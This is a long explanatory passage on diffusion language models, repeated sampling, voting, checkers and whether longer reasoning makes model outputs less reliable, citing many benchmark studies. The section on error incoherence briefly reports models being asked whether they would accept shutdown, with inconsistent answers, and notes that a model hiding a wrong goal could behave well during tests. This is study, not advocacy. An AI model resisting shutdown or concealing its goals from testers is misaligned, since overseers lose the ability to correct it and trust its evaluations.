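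*Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback* (2026) separates the effect of writing order from that of writing in parallel. On GSM8K, systems that committed tokens only at the frontier, where the finished text ends, scored 3 to 46 points higher than systems that committed high-confidence tokens anywhere in the block. Committing several tokens per pass instead of one changed accuracy by at most two points. Parallel writing alone lowered accuracy by a few points on only one of the tasks tested, the MATH-500 mathematics problems.

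This is consistent with the theory of shared information. Once the earlier steps of a school mathematics problem are known, there are few choices for the next few tokens, so they share little information and can safely be written together. Shuffling a list leaves many choices open, and parallel writing fails whatever order the tokens are written in. At least for calculations, a system can write several tokens per pass and avoid most of the added errors if it doesn't write later steps before earlier ones.

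### Committing only well-supported tokens

He and colleagues designed a method that tries to tell when a token can safely be committed. It makes two checks, both with information from a single pass:

1. The prediction must be reliable in itself. Either its probability is very high, or its probability is moderate and the model's last several layers agree on the token without losing confidence in it.
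2. The text before it must be mostly settled. The system adds up the entropies of all earlier positions that will still be blank after the pass, and commits the token only if the total is below a fixed limit.

The second check came from an experiment with 2,000 correct arithmetic solutions. The team hid the final answer and some of the digits in the working, then had two models predict the answer in one pass. For the same problem and number of hidden digits, the error rate was 17 to 30 percentage points higher when the models' predictions of the hidden digits were less certain.

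This entropy check guards well against jumping ahead. When LLaDA could commit any token with a probability of at least 0.9 anywhere in the text, it scored 54.6% on GSM8K. Forcing it to work through blocks of 32 tokens in order raised the score to 76.4%. Using the entropy check instead, without fixed blocks, raised it to 78.9%.

The full method improves less on existing practice. On MBPP, it scored 40.6% at 35.9 tokens a second, while Fast-dLLM at its usual threshold scored 40.2% at 33.1. Across eight combinations of model and task, it was more accurate than Fast-dLLM in seven, though by only one or two problems in five of those, and faster in only two. The results mainly show that a system can keep its accuracy without fixed blocks, and the method is little faster than a well-tuned threshold.

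Checks based on confidence can also miss false statements. According to *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), DiffusionGemma's confidence when it committed tokens predicted whether its answers were correct on mathematics problems but not on factual recall. Waiting to commit tokens until the model is confident may therefore not prevent a wrong name or date.

### Whether revision repairs errors

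Defenders of diffusion models reply that these models can revise what they have written. A left-to-right model can only add a correction later in the text. If a block contains "New Angeles", a later pass takes both words as input and can change one of them. Revision could raise the recovery rate in the two-state model of errors and recovery.

Only some diffusion models can revise tokens they have already written. As Google explains, a masked model locks in a token once it has filled a blank. A model trained on random tokens predicts every position again in each pass, so it can replace an earlier choice that no longer fits. The first revision may still fail, since a model that changes both words of "New Angeles" at once may write "Los York". And if the correct city was New York, the model has little basis for correcting "Los Angeles", because the two words fit together.

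The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an example of successful revision. Researchers asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to work out 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning. Gemma 4 wrote −1, did the calculation, and then had to add a correction to −25. DiffusionGemma also began with −1 but changed it to −15 and then to −25, so its finished text opened with the correct answer. This is a single chosen example with thinking switched off, and a left-to-right model that can calculate first doesn't have to guess the answer.

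The ability to revise any square, which should be an advantage in Sudoku, did not help DiffusionGemma until it was trained on the puzzles. Before that training, it solved none of them, despite making about 41 passes per block. Afterwards, it solved 84.4% with about 11 passes.

Kang and colleagues tested two ways to let a masked model revise its output without retraining it. Both methods turn doubtful tokens back into blanks, and neither improved results on their list tasks. They note that other researchers have had more success by training models to revise.

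*LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of that approach. The model was trained on text with both blanks and wrong tokens, so that it learned to fill the blanks and correct the wrong tokens. One threshold determines when it fills a blank, and another determines when it replaces a token that is no longer its top prediction. A "speedy" mode lowers the first threshold and relies on later edits to fix the mistakes, while a "quality" mode keeps it high.

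| 100-billion-weight version | Average score | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA2.0, without editing | 72.43 | 3.08 |
| LLaDA2.1, speedy mode | 72.34 | 5.93 |
| LLaDA2.1, quality mode | 73.54 | 3.64 |

Speedy mode nearly doubled the tokens per pass while the average score barely changed. Scores fell on some tasks, such as from 41.58 to 37.11 on the programming test BigCodeBench, and rose on others, such as from 66.88 to 72.55 on the trivia test TriviaQA. LLaDA2.1 also had extra training, including reinforcement learning, so these results can't be attributed to editing alone.

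A cleaner comparison keeps the weights the same. Bie and colleagues ran their models in speedy mode and switched on a feature that lets a model edit earlier blocks as well as the current one. The large model's average over ten tests rose from 70.69 to 72.67, and its score on a set of logic puzzles rose from 84.2 to 88.2. The 16-billion-weight version gained only 0.6 points on average. Revision therefore repairs some errors, but it also reduces speed, since tokens per pass fell by about 12% in both versions.

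Editing doesn't repair every error. Bie and colleagues report that writing in parallel still produced a higher error rate than writing from left to right. Very low thresholds led to repeated phrases that editing only partly removed. They recommend quality mode for general conversation.

Mann and colleagues found that revision also lets a model start the next block shortly before it finishes the current one. The new block's first tokens may depend on text that is about to change, but later passes can correct them. Across DiffusionGemma and two versions of LLaDA2.1, starting early made generation 11.5% to 14.5% faster and changed average accuracy by less than one point in either direction. Revision seems able to correct the small errors this introduces, at least when the current block is almost settled.

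A model's design determines how much of a long answer it can still revise. DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens and can change tokens only in the block it is working on. An answer of 4,000 tokens takes about 16 blocks. If the model writes a wrong figure in the second block and finishes that block without correcting it, it has to continue from the mistake, just as a left-to-right model would.

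## The view that saved time can buy reliability

A diffusion model can revise the block it is writing, but any model can use saved time to generate more answers. One that writes fifteen times as fast can finish fifteen answers in the time a slow model needs for one. Xiaomi made this argument when it launched its 1,000-token-a-second mode in June 2026. Until then, the company wrote, users with a hard problem could only "wait for one answer and pray it's correct". A fast model can check its attempts in the background and correct itself. The answer that reaches the user may then be wrong less often, even though each attempt is as likely to be wrong as before.

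The basic technique is repeated sampling, which means drawing several independent answers to the same question and then choosing one. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer, can rise substantially as the number of attempts grows. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of issues from real software projects with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. But a user wants one answer, so the benefit depends on how the system chooses among the attempts.

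### Letting the answers vote

The simplest method is majority voting, which picks the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right with probability p on each of five independent tries. The vote is right if at least three tries are, which has probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Five votes raise accuracy from 70% to 84% when p = 0.7, but lower it from 40% to 32% when p = 0.4. With 25 votes, accuracy is 98% in the first case and 15% in the second.

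Voting therefore strengthens the model's existing tendencies. It filters out most random errors, which rarely get enough votes to win, but it selects systematic errors because they appear in most samples.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as it is the most common. If a model solves a problem 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets about 10% of the votes, and a large vote will almost always be right. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that as the number of votes grows, accuracy approaches a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers. For simple voting, the limit is the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right.

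Extra votes can lower accuracy on a mixed set of questions. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 70% of the time on 60 questions and 40% of the time on another 40. A single try gets 58% right on average. A majority vote of 25 tries gets 65%, but a vote of 101 gets only 61%, because it gets nearly all of the harder questions wrong. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, conclude that a vote usually settles within a few dozen samples, after which more samples only increase the system's confidence in wrong answers.

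The gap between coverage and voting can be very large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analysed up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older small model, on 128 competition mathematics problems. Coverage reached 98%, but the accuracy of majority voting levelled off near 43%. On more than half of the problems, the model produced the right answer at least once, but the most common answer was wrong.

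### When the voters share a mistake

Polling different models might seem to solve this problem, since they needn't make the same mistakes. How much it helps depends on the correlation ρ between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the models always succeed and fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for how much the share of right votes varies. It implies that N correlated votes are worth only

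N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, 64 votes are worth about 4.7, and no number of votes is worth more than 5.

Different models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Some of that shortfall probably arose because the weaker models' votes counted as much as the best model's.

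Voting can also fail when models judge other models' work. In *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), models looked for faulty steps in mathematical solutions. On altered problems, majority voting cut one of GPT-OSS 20B's scores from 76.3% to 32.0%, which the paper attributes to a wrong rule that the model applied consistently. If the score counts yes-or-no judgements, voting alone can't explain the whole drop. With 23.7% of individual judgements wrong, at most about 47% of the majority votes can be wrong, because each wrong majority requires more than half of its votes to be wrong. The paper's advice still agrees with the theory: voting helps a model that has learned the right rule but sometimes misapplies it. Another model, Qwen3-14B, got its best score for locating errors when voting was used after extra training on the task.

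### Sampling until a checker accepts

In best-of-n sampling, the system generates n answers, a checker scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. As *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out, a strong checker can find a correct answer that is too rare to win a vote. If the checker only accepts or rejects answers, as a test suite does, the system can keep sampling until the checker accepts one.

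The accuracy of accepted answers follows from three numbers. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, s the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Each attempt gives an accepted right answer with probability ps and an accepted wrong answer with probability (1 − p)f. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

ps ÷ (ps + (1 − p)f)

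If a checker has s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the answers it accepts are right 90% of the time when p = 0.5, but only 50% of the time when p = 0.1. These percentages don't depend on the number of attempts, which isn't in the formula. More attempts only raise the chance that the checker accepts something, as the table shows for p = 0.1.

| Attempts allowed | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
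|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| 10 | 43% | 43% | 14% |
| 20 | 49% | 49% | 2% |

With ten attempts instead of one, the numbers of right and wrong answers accepted both grow nearly fivefold, so the error rate per accepted answer stays at 50%.

If a checker accepts a fraction s of right answers and a fraction f of wrong ones, it multiplies the odds that an answer is right by s/f. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, that factor is 9. If the model's answers are right half the time (p = 0.5), 90% of the accepted answers are right. At p = 0.1, only 50% are, though lowering f to 0.01 would raise this to 91%. A sound proof checker has f = 0, so every proof it accepts is valid, and extra attempts can only help. A low s matters less, because the system can make up for rejected right answers by sampling more.

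On a mixture of tasks, accuracy falls as the system makes more attempts. Suppose half of the tasks have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0.1. After one attempt at each task, 79% of the accepted answers are right, because most of them come from the easier tasks. With more attempts, the system also produces accepted answers for nearly all the hard tasks, and accuracy falls towards 70%.

### How the limit works in practice

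Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this limit on short programming problems. They used the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the checker, then ran the accepted programs through much more thorough tests to see which were right. In one problem, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. An accepted solution turned decimals into whole numbers, and the ordinary tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

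Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the ordinary tests but fail the thorough ones. As a result, some weak models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, even with unlimited attempts. The models are now old. Stroebl and colleagues also found that a subset of tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect, so a developer could improve those tests to raise the accuracy that repeated attempts can reach.

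They also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong answer does harm. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an accepted wrong answer costs C, and no answer is worth 0. If accepted answers are right with probability A, their average value is

A − C(1 − A)

which is positive only if A is above C/(1 + C). At C = 4, accepted answers have to be right more than 80% of the time. Easy tasks meet that standard, but the tasks still unsolved after a few attempts are mostly hard ones and may not. With C = 4, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four models in this test, even if attempts cost nothing. If mistakes are costly enough, the best number is zero.

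Iyengar found that f also depends on the model. The ordinary HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while f is the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. A strong model's mistakes are subtler, but it makes fewer of them. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program, then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Still, a developer who switches to a better model can't assume that the old tests will catch the same share of its mistakes.

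When a language model is the checker, f can be very high. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on answers to 500 mathematics problems. A randomly chosen judge accepted 93.1% of right answers and 50.7% of wrong ones, so a judge's acceptance less than doubled the odds that an answer was right. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised both figures, to 95.5% and 53.4%, and hardly changed the final accuracy. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking more judges mostly repeated the mistake. The judges' errors varied more on graduate-level science questions, where using nine verdicts instead of one raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system chose from 64 answers.

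More tests may not help if the model that writes them misunderstands the task. *Verification Trap* (2026) gave models programming tasks with a false premise, then counted how often the system chose a wrong program when at least one of the 64 available was right. Raising the number of model-written tests from 5 to 30 left that rate unchanged on one set of problems and lowered it by less than 3 percentage points on another.

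There are better ways to improve a checker than adding more of the same. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and separate criteria all improve a model's judging, and that better judging directly improves best-of-n selection on long agent tasks. But a checker that works well in one field can work poorly in another. In Iyengar's data, a score that combined many weak checkers picked right answers on 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions, it picked right answers only about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single judge.

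A checker can reduce the number of problems solved when the system gets only one attempt. Iyengar found that an agent fixed 32.5% of a set of software issues when it submitted its first attempts unchecked. When a model filtered these attempts first, the share fell to 25.1%, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. The filter also blocked wrong fixes, so it could still be worthwhile if wrong fixes are harmful.

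### What speed adds to parallel sampling

Voting and best-of-n don't require fast generation if the operator has enough chips. Their samples are independent, so a slow model can generate ten in parallel in about the time the slowest one takes.

In June, Xiaomi charged three times its standard price for about ten times the speed. Ten answers generated one after another in the fast mode cost as much as 30 standard answers. A customer could instead send ten requests to the standard service at once, pay for ten answers, and wait only somewhat longer than for one. For independent samples, the fast mode is therefore worth its price only if the customer needs the final result sooner.

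Speed helps more clearly when each attempt depends on the last, as when a coding agent reads an error message and tries again. Suppose a model writes 2,500 tokens per attempt, followed by ten seconds of tests. At 50 tokens a second, one round takes 60 seconds. At 750 tokens a second, it takes about 13, so the fast model can complete four rounds in a minute. If each round has a 50% chance of success and the tests make no mistakes, the chance of success within a minute rises from 50% to 94%. That chance may be higher if the model uses earlier failures to improve its next attempt, and will be lower if it repeats a systematic error.

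Sequential attempts also save work. With the same 50% chance of success and a limit of four, a system that stops at the first accepted answer makes 1.9 attempts on average. A system that runs four in parallel always makes all four and succeeds equally often. Iyengar simulated early stopping using measured success rates on programming-contest problems. Stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the sampling budget and lowered accuracy by less than a quarter of a point. The savings were modest because the models never solved most of the problems, so the system usually had no accepted answer to stop at.

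### Waiting for the slowest answer

A single long answer can delay parallel sampling, because the vote isn't complete until every answer has arrived. If one answer in ten is unusually long, a batch of 64 almost certainly contains at least one long answer. Liang, Huang and colleagues found in *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) that long answers are also more likely to be wrong. On one competition problem, wrong solutions averaged 42,500 tokens and right ones 35,300.

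Limited memory adds to the delay. Each line of reasoning has its own KV cache, which grows with every token. Once the caches fill the chip's memory, the software suspends some lines until others finish. In one test of voting, this waiting took about 40% of the total time.

Liang and colleagues' method, STEP, uses the shortage of memory as a signal to drop the least promising lines:

1. A small network reads the model's internal values at the end of each reasoning step and estimates the chance that the line will end in a right answer. The team trained it on 5,000 right and 5,000 wrong solutions.
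2. Whenever the memory is full, the system deletes the line with the lowest average score, so no line has to wait.
3. The remaining lines vote, and those with higher scores count for more.

On HMMT-25, a set of 30 competition problems, STEP reached 70% accuracy with the small model Qwen3-4B. Ordinary voting reached 65% and took about two and a half times as long. The weighted vote seems to explain the better accuracy, because accuracy was 71.7% when the team kept all 64 lines and weighted them by their scores. Deleting lines saved time but may have slightly reduced accuracy.

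The same tests show how much time reliability costs on a single chip. The table gives averages over HMMT-25 and the previous year's problems.

| Qwen3-4B on one chip | Accuracy | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning | 51.7% | 184 |
| Vote of 64 lines | 57.9% | 2,055 |
| STEP, starting with 64 lines | 64.2% | 856 |

STEP took almost five times as long as a single line of reasoning. If it ran five times as fast, it would finish in about the time a single line takes at the original speed, and be right 64% of the time instead of 52%. This is good evidence for Xiaomi's argument, although it covers only problems with short answers that a program can compare. Liang and colleagues say that open-ended tasks such as writing code would need another way to combine the results, and that the time saved depends on the hardware and software.

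Methods that compare unfinished answers have to wait more often. In beam search, a system extends several partial solutions by one step, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. Each step lasts until the slowest candidate is finished. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) found that waiting typically took 20% to 55% of the total time when a small model solved mathematics problems, with higher shares on harder problems.

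Parallel lines that work independently often rediscover the same facts, so *Share More, Search Less* (2026) let them exchange findings as they went, which raised accuracy at about the same waiting time. In *ThreadWeaver*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used parallel work to save time, by training a model to divide a single solution into parts that it could write simultaneously. Its average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 71.9%, compared with 72.2% for a comparable sequential model. It was 1.14 to 1.53 times as fast as that model, measured in tokens on the longest path.

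### When to stop sampling

A system that samples answers one after another can stop as soon as they agree. This saves tokens but often takes longer than voting in parallel. *Seer Self-Consistency* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using a 7-billion-weight model on 500 mathematics problems. Ordinary parallel voting used 29,800 tokens and took 8.4 seconds per problem. Two sequential methods used 19,400 and 22,200 tokens but took 12.4 and 13.9 seconds.

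Ji and colleagues' own method, SeerSC, sets the number of samples in advance. The model first gives several quick answers without reasoning. If they nearly all agree, the system runs one line of reasoning. If they disagree somewhat, it runs half the maximum number in parallel, and if they disagree more, it runs the maximum. On the same problems, this took 5.3 seconds and 17,700 tokens. Accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 93.9% for full voting and 90.0% for a single line of reasoning. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, it cut the time by only about 4%. The method is also weak against systematic errors, because a problem gets only one line of reasoning when the quick answers agree on the same wrong result.

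Stopping a parallel vote as soon as the answers agree can greatly reduce accuracy. *MARS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem on which 89% of the lines of reasoning at first favoured a wrong answer, and the right answer took the lead only later. On the 30 problems of one competition, a rule that stopped the vote when the leading answer looked stable cut accuracy from 70% to 35%.

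MARS instead estimates whether the leading answer could still lose its lead. It regularly interrupts each line of reasoning to get its current answer and estimates the chance that this answer will change. Each line that switches from the leading answer to the runner-up reduces the lead by two votes. Suppose the leading answer has 300 votes and the runner-up has 150, and 200 of the lines supporting the leading answer are still running while all other lines have finished. If each of those 200 has a 30% chance of switching, the expected worst-case loss is 200 × 0.3 × 2 = 120 votes. This is less than the lead of 150, so the system stops. At 40%, the expected loss is 160, so it continues.

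This rule saved 25% to 47% of the tokens that ordinary voting used, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.6 points. But it is designed only to reproduce the full vote's result, so it also reproduces the vote's systematic errors. The savings are also in tokens rather than time, and the system adds a delay because it has to finish 16 sample lines before it starts the rest.

Huang and colleagues treat the whole choice as a trade-off. For each question, their system picks the method and number of samples with the highest value of

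accuracy − λ_T × tokens − λ_L × latency

where λ_T and λ_L are the prices that the user puts on a token and on a second of waiting. A small network predicts the accuracy of each option from the question. Suppose beam search would be right 50% of the time after 40 seconds, and a few independent samples 40% of the time after 5 seconds. If tokens are free and each second costs 0.002, beam search wins by 0.42 to 0.39. If each second costs 0.01, the independent samples win by 0.35 to 0.10.

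In tests with a small mathematics model, this flexible choice gave better accuracy than any fixed method using the same resources. As the penalty for waiting increased, the system moved from beam search to simpler methods with fewer samples. Faster generation has the opposite effect. If everything runs ten times as fast, each option's latency penalty falls to a tenth, so the thorough method is worth using on more questions.

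### A weaker model with more tries

A user can switch to a smaller model and try more often instead of running the same model faster. Together AI's *GLM-5.3 vs. GLM-5.3 Flash on DeepSWE* (2026) compares a large open model with a smaller version distilled from it. Each model attempted 113 software tasks four times.

| | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with one attempt | 69.0% | 63.4% |
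| Solved in at least one of two | 81.1% | 77.1% |
| Solved in at least one of four | 87.6% | 85.0% |
| Tasks solved in all four | 48 | 39 |
| Attempts that broke a working feature's test | 4.4% | 6.9% |
| Average time per attempt | 35 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average cost per attempt | $3.99 | $0.24 |

Flash trails by 5.6 points with one attempt and by 2.6 with four. Together AI concludes that the smaller model lost consistency rather than ability, and that retries can restore that consistency. The company sells inference, so it earns more when customers make more attempts. The size of the one-attempt gap is also uncertain. The vendor Qubrid reports that Z.ai, which developed the models, measured 66.9% and 63.4%, a gap of 3.5 points.

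The result shows a saving in money more than time. Four Flash attempts cost $0.96, about a quarter of the price of one attempt by the larger GLM-5.3. But Flash is only about a third faster, so four attempts in a row would take about 104 minutes, compared with 35 for one GLM-5.3 attempt. To save time, a user would have to run them in parallel.

The 85.0% also depends on having a way to recognize the successful attempt. The benchmark uses hidden tests, which a real customer doesn't have. Someone who has to accept the first result has a 63.4% success rate, and reading four proposed changes to find the right one takes a person's time. If every attempt has to succeed, Flash is clearly worse, with 39 tasks against 48.

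Together AI recommends running Flash first and switching to GLM-5.3 only if a checker rejects the result. It reports that this solves 80.9% of the tasks at an average cost of $1.70 per task. That cost matches a perfect, free checker, since every task costs $0.24 and the 36.6% that Flash fails cost another $3.99 each. With the imperfect checker from the earlier example (s = 0.9 and f = 0.1), and no check on the larger model's answers, the combination would solve about 78% of the tasks at $1.81 per task. It would still solve more tasks than GLM-5.3 alone, at a lower cost, but the checker would accept a wrong Flash answer on about 4% of all tasks.

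A faster model can also be more consistent. In a second comparison by Together AI, GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 minutes per attempt, against GLM-5.3's 35, and solved 61 tasks in all four attempts, against 48. Sol also scored higher with one attempt, by 72.7% to 69.0%. When one success in two attempts was enough, both models scored about 81%. GLM-5.3 led when more attempts were allowed, by 87.6% to 85.8% with four. For a user without a good checker, Sol was both faster and more reliable, at about twice the price.

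## The view that longer thinking makes outputs less reliable

A fast model can use the time it saves to think longer before giving one answer, instead of making several attempts. At 750 tokens a second, it writes 10,000 thinking tokens in about 13 seconds, while a model at 50 tokens a second needs 200 seconds. Some researchers doubt that longer thinking always helps. They have found tasks on which models do worse the longer they think, and evidence that longer thinking is associated with less predictable mistakes. If they are right, an answer produced after long thinking isn't automatically safer than a quick one. Their claim is narrower than LeCun's argument that every extra token adds risk, because it concerns particular tasks and kinds of mistake.

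### Splitting errors into two parts

The best-known evidence comes from Hägele and colleagues, who had models answer each question at least 30 times. They then split the error into a systematic part and a random part:

total error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is the random share of the error, added up over all questions:

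incoherence = variance ÷ total error

It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

The arithmetic is easiest for programming tasks. Suppose each task has one test, which the model passes with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The table compares two invented models on ten such tasks.

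| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it never passes | 4 | 1 |
| Tasks it passes half the time | 4 | 3 |
| Tasks it always passes | 2 | 6 |
| Bias² | 5 | 1.75 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total error | 6 | 2.5 |
| Incoherence | 17% | 30% |

The newer model has less systematic error and less random error, but its systematic error fell faster. A larger share of the remaining error is therefore random, and the model's incoherence nearly doubled.

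On a single task of this kind, incoherence is p(1 − p) ÷ (1 − p) = p, which is the pass rate. A model that improves from a 20% pass rate to 80% becomes four times as incoherent on that task.

### Reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, made repairs to real software projects, and answered questions about safety, such as whether they would accept being switched off. For the multiple-choice questions, the team used a version of the formula that works with probabilities, and two other versions gave similar results.

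For every model and kind of task tested, errors were more random on the questions that made the models think longest or take the most actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

The effect of model size was less consistent. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The team also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so incoherence rose. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted incoherence better than model size did.

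Based on these results, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

### Whether "incoherence" is the right word

Critics object that this measure has little to do with what people normally mean by incoherence. A program that always prints the same wrong answer scores 0, or perfectly coherent, while a model that fails at random one time in a million scores almost 1. The measure also doesn't account for whether the steps within one answer fit together, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

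Hägele and colleagues have accepted part of this criticism and revised their summary to use the term "error incoherence" and clarify that the measure describes the makeup of a model's errors, not their number. Someone choosing between the two models in the table should therefore look at total error first. Incoherence then helps to predict whether another attempt would fix a failure.

The critics also dispute the conclusion about industrial accidents. The measure could in principle detect a model that consistently pursued a wrong goal, because its errors would be systematic, but a model that hid such a goal would behave well during tests and make few errors. Most of the systematic errors in this study probably reflect missing knowledge or skill rather than a wrong goal. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can show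 about hidden or open-ended goals. The study is good evidence of how the models of 2025 failed at exams and coding, but only weak evidence of how a far more capable system would misbehave.

### Long thinking or hard questions

Another objection is that models think longer about harder questions. In this study, accuracy was lower on the questions with the longest reasoning, so difficulty could explain both the length and the randomness.

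Hägele and colleagues tested this by comparing runs of the same question. They split the runs at the median amount of thinking for that question, and did the same with the number of actions in the software tasks. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, although average accuracy was similar in both groups. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this, because both groups answered the same questions. The similar accuracy also makes it unlikely that the link between pass rate and incoherence is responsible.

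This comparison still doesn't show that long thinking causes random errors. A run may be long because the model made a mistake and had trouble recovering from it. The questions could also produce the pattern. If a short argument can support only one of the four options, but long arguments can support three, answers from long runs will vary more, whichever model is used.

A better test of cause is to change the amount of thinking deliberately. When models were given larger thinking budgets on graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Runs that became long on their own, however, were much more incoherent. Unusually long thinking therefore seems to be more a sign of incoherence than a cause of it, and an operator could check those answers more carefully.

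### Tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy

The Hot Mess study is about the kind of errors, not their number. For evidence that accuracy itself can fall, researchers often cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a study by Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) that shares several authors with the Hot Mess study. They varied the length of thinking in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked the model for a set amount of thinking. In the natural version, they let the model determine the length, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The natural version has the same weakness as the comparison of long and short runs, since a model may write more because it is struggling.

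The simplest task was counting with distractions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it thought longer. In the natural version with five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%. In its reasoning, it often reached the simple answer, then returned to the irrelevant numbers.

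OpenAI's o3 was mostly steady on this task but had trouble with trivial questions that resembled famous puzzles. In one example, there is a 50.7% chance that two people in a room of n share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. Models treated this as the birthday paradox and started a complicated calculation. Adding more distractions helped o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognize.

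In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a 0.73 correlation to actual grades. Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study hours when it didn't think. As it thought longer, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of students with their actual grades largely prevented this.

The last task was a set of logic puzzles in which clues determine facts such as who lives in which house. In the natural version, long answers were less accurate than short ones because the models kept testing new possibilities and treating sound deductions as uncertain. The controlled version gave mixed results. Opus 4 first improved with more thinking, then got worse, then recovered. As in the Hot Mess study, long thinking was more strongly linked to unreliable answers when it arose on its own than when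 the researchers had asked for it.

Gema and colleagues built or chose these tasks to find failures. On four standard sets of arithmetic problems, accuracy stayed high however long the models thought. The study therefore shows that extra thinking can reduce accuracy, but not how often this happens in ordinary use. The counting task is the most relevant to practice, because agents often work with long prompts full of irrelevant documents.

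### Right answers that turn wrong

Two studies from 2026 checked, question by question, whether models find the right answer and then abandon it. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each line and made it answer immediately. It mainly tested models that read images as well as text. On 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers, the model gave the right answer at some point but finished with a wrong one.

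If the models had stopped at the first right answer, their average accuracy would have been nearly 10 points higher. No real system could do this, because the researchers used the answer key to find the stopping point. The figure also includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options at each of ten checks. It has about a 69% chance of being right at least once in the first nine checks and wrong at the tenth, in which case this method counts it as having lost a right answer.

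Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter less for free-form answers, yet the models lost right answers at a higher rate there. This is a reasonable argument that some of the losses are real, though the free-form questions may also have been harder. Making the models stop earlier shortened their reasoning but didn't reduce the share of right answers they lost. In a sample of 4,842 such failures, most came from faulty logic or from misreading the image on a second look, and few came from arithmetic.

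Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, describe a model that had the right answer to a competition problem, 220, after 4,000 tokens. It then checked its work, concluded that it had counted some cases twice, and by 8,000 tokens had changed the answer to 198.

The team controlled the amount of thinking by cutting the model off at a set limit, or by adding the word "Wait" when it was about to stop early. The table shows the accuracy of a 32-billion-weight version of DeepSeek R1 on 60 AIME problems.

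| Thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

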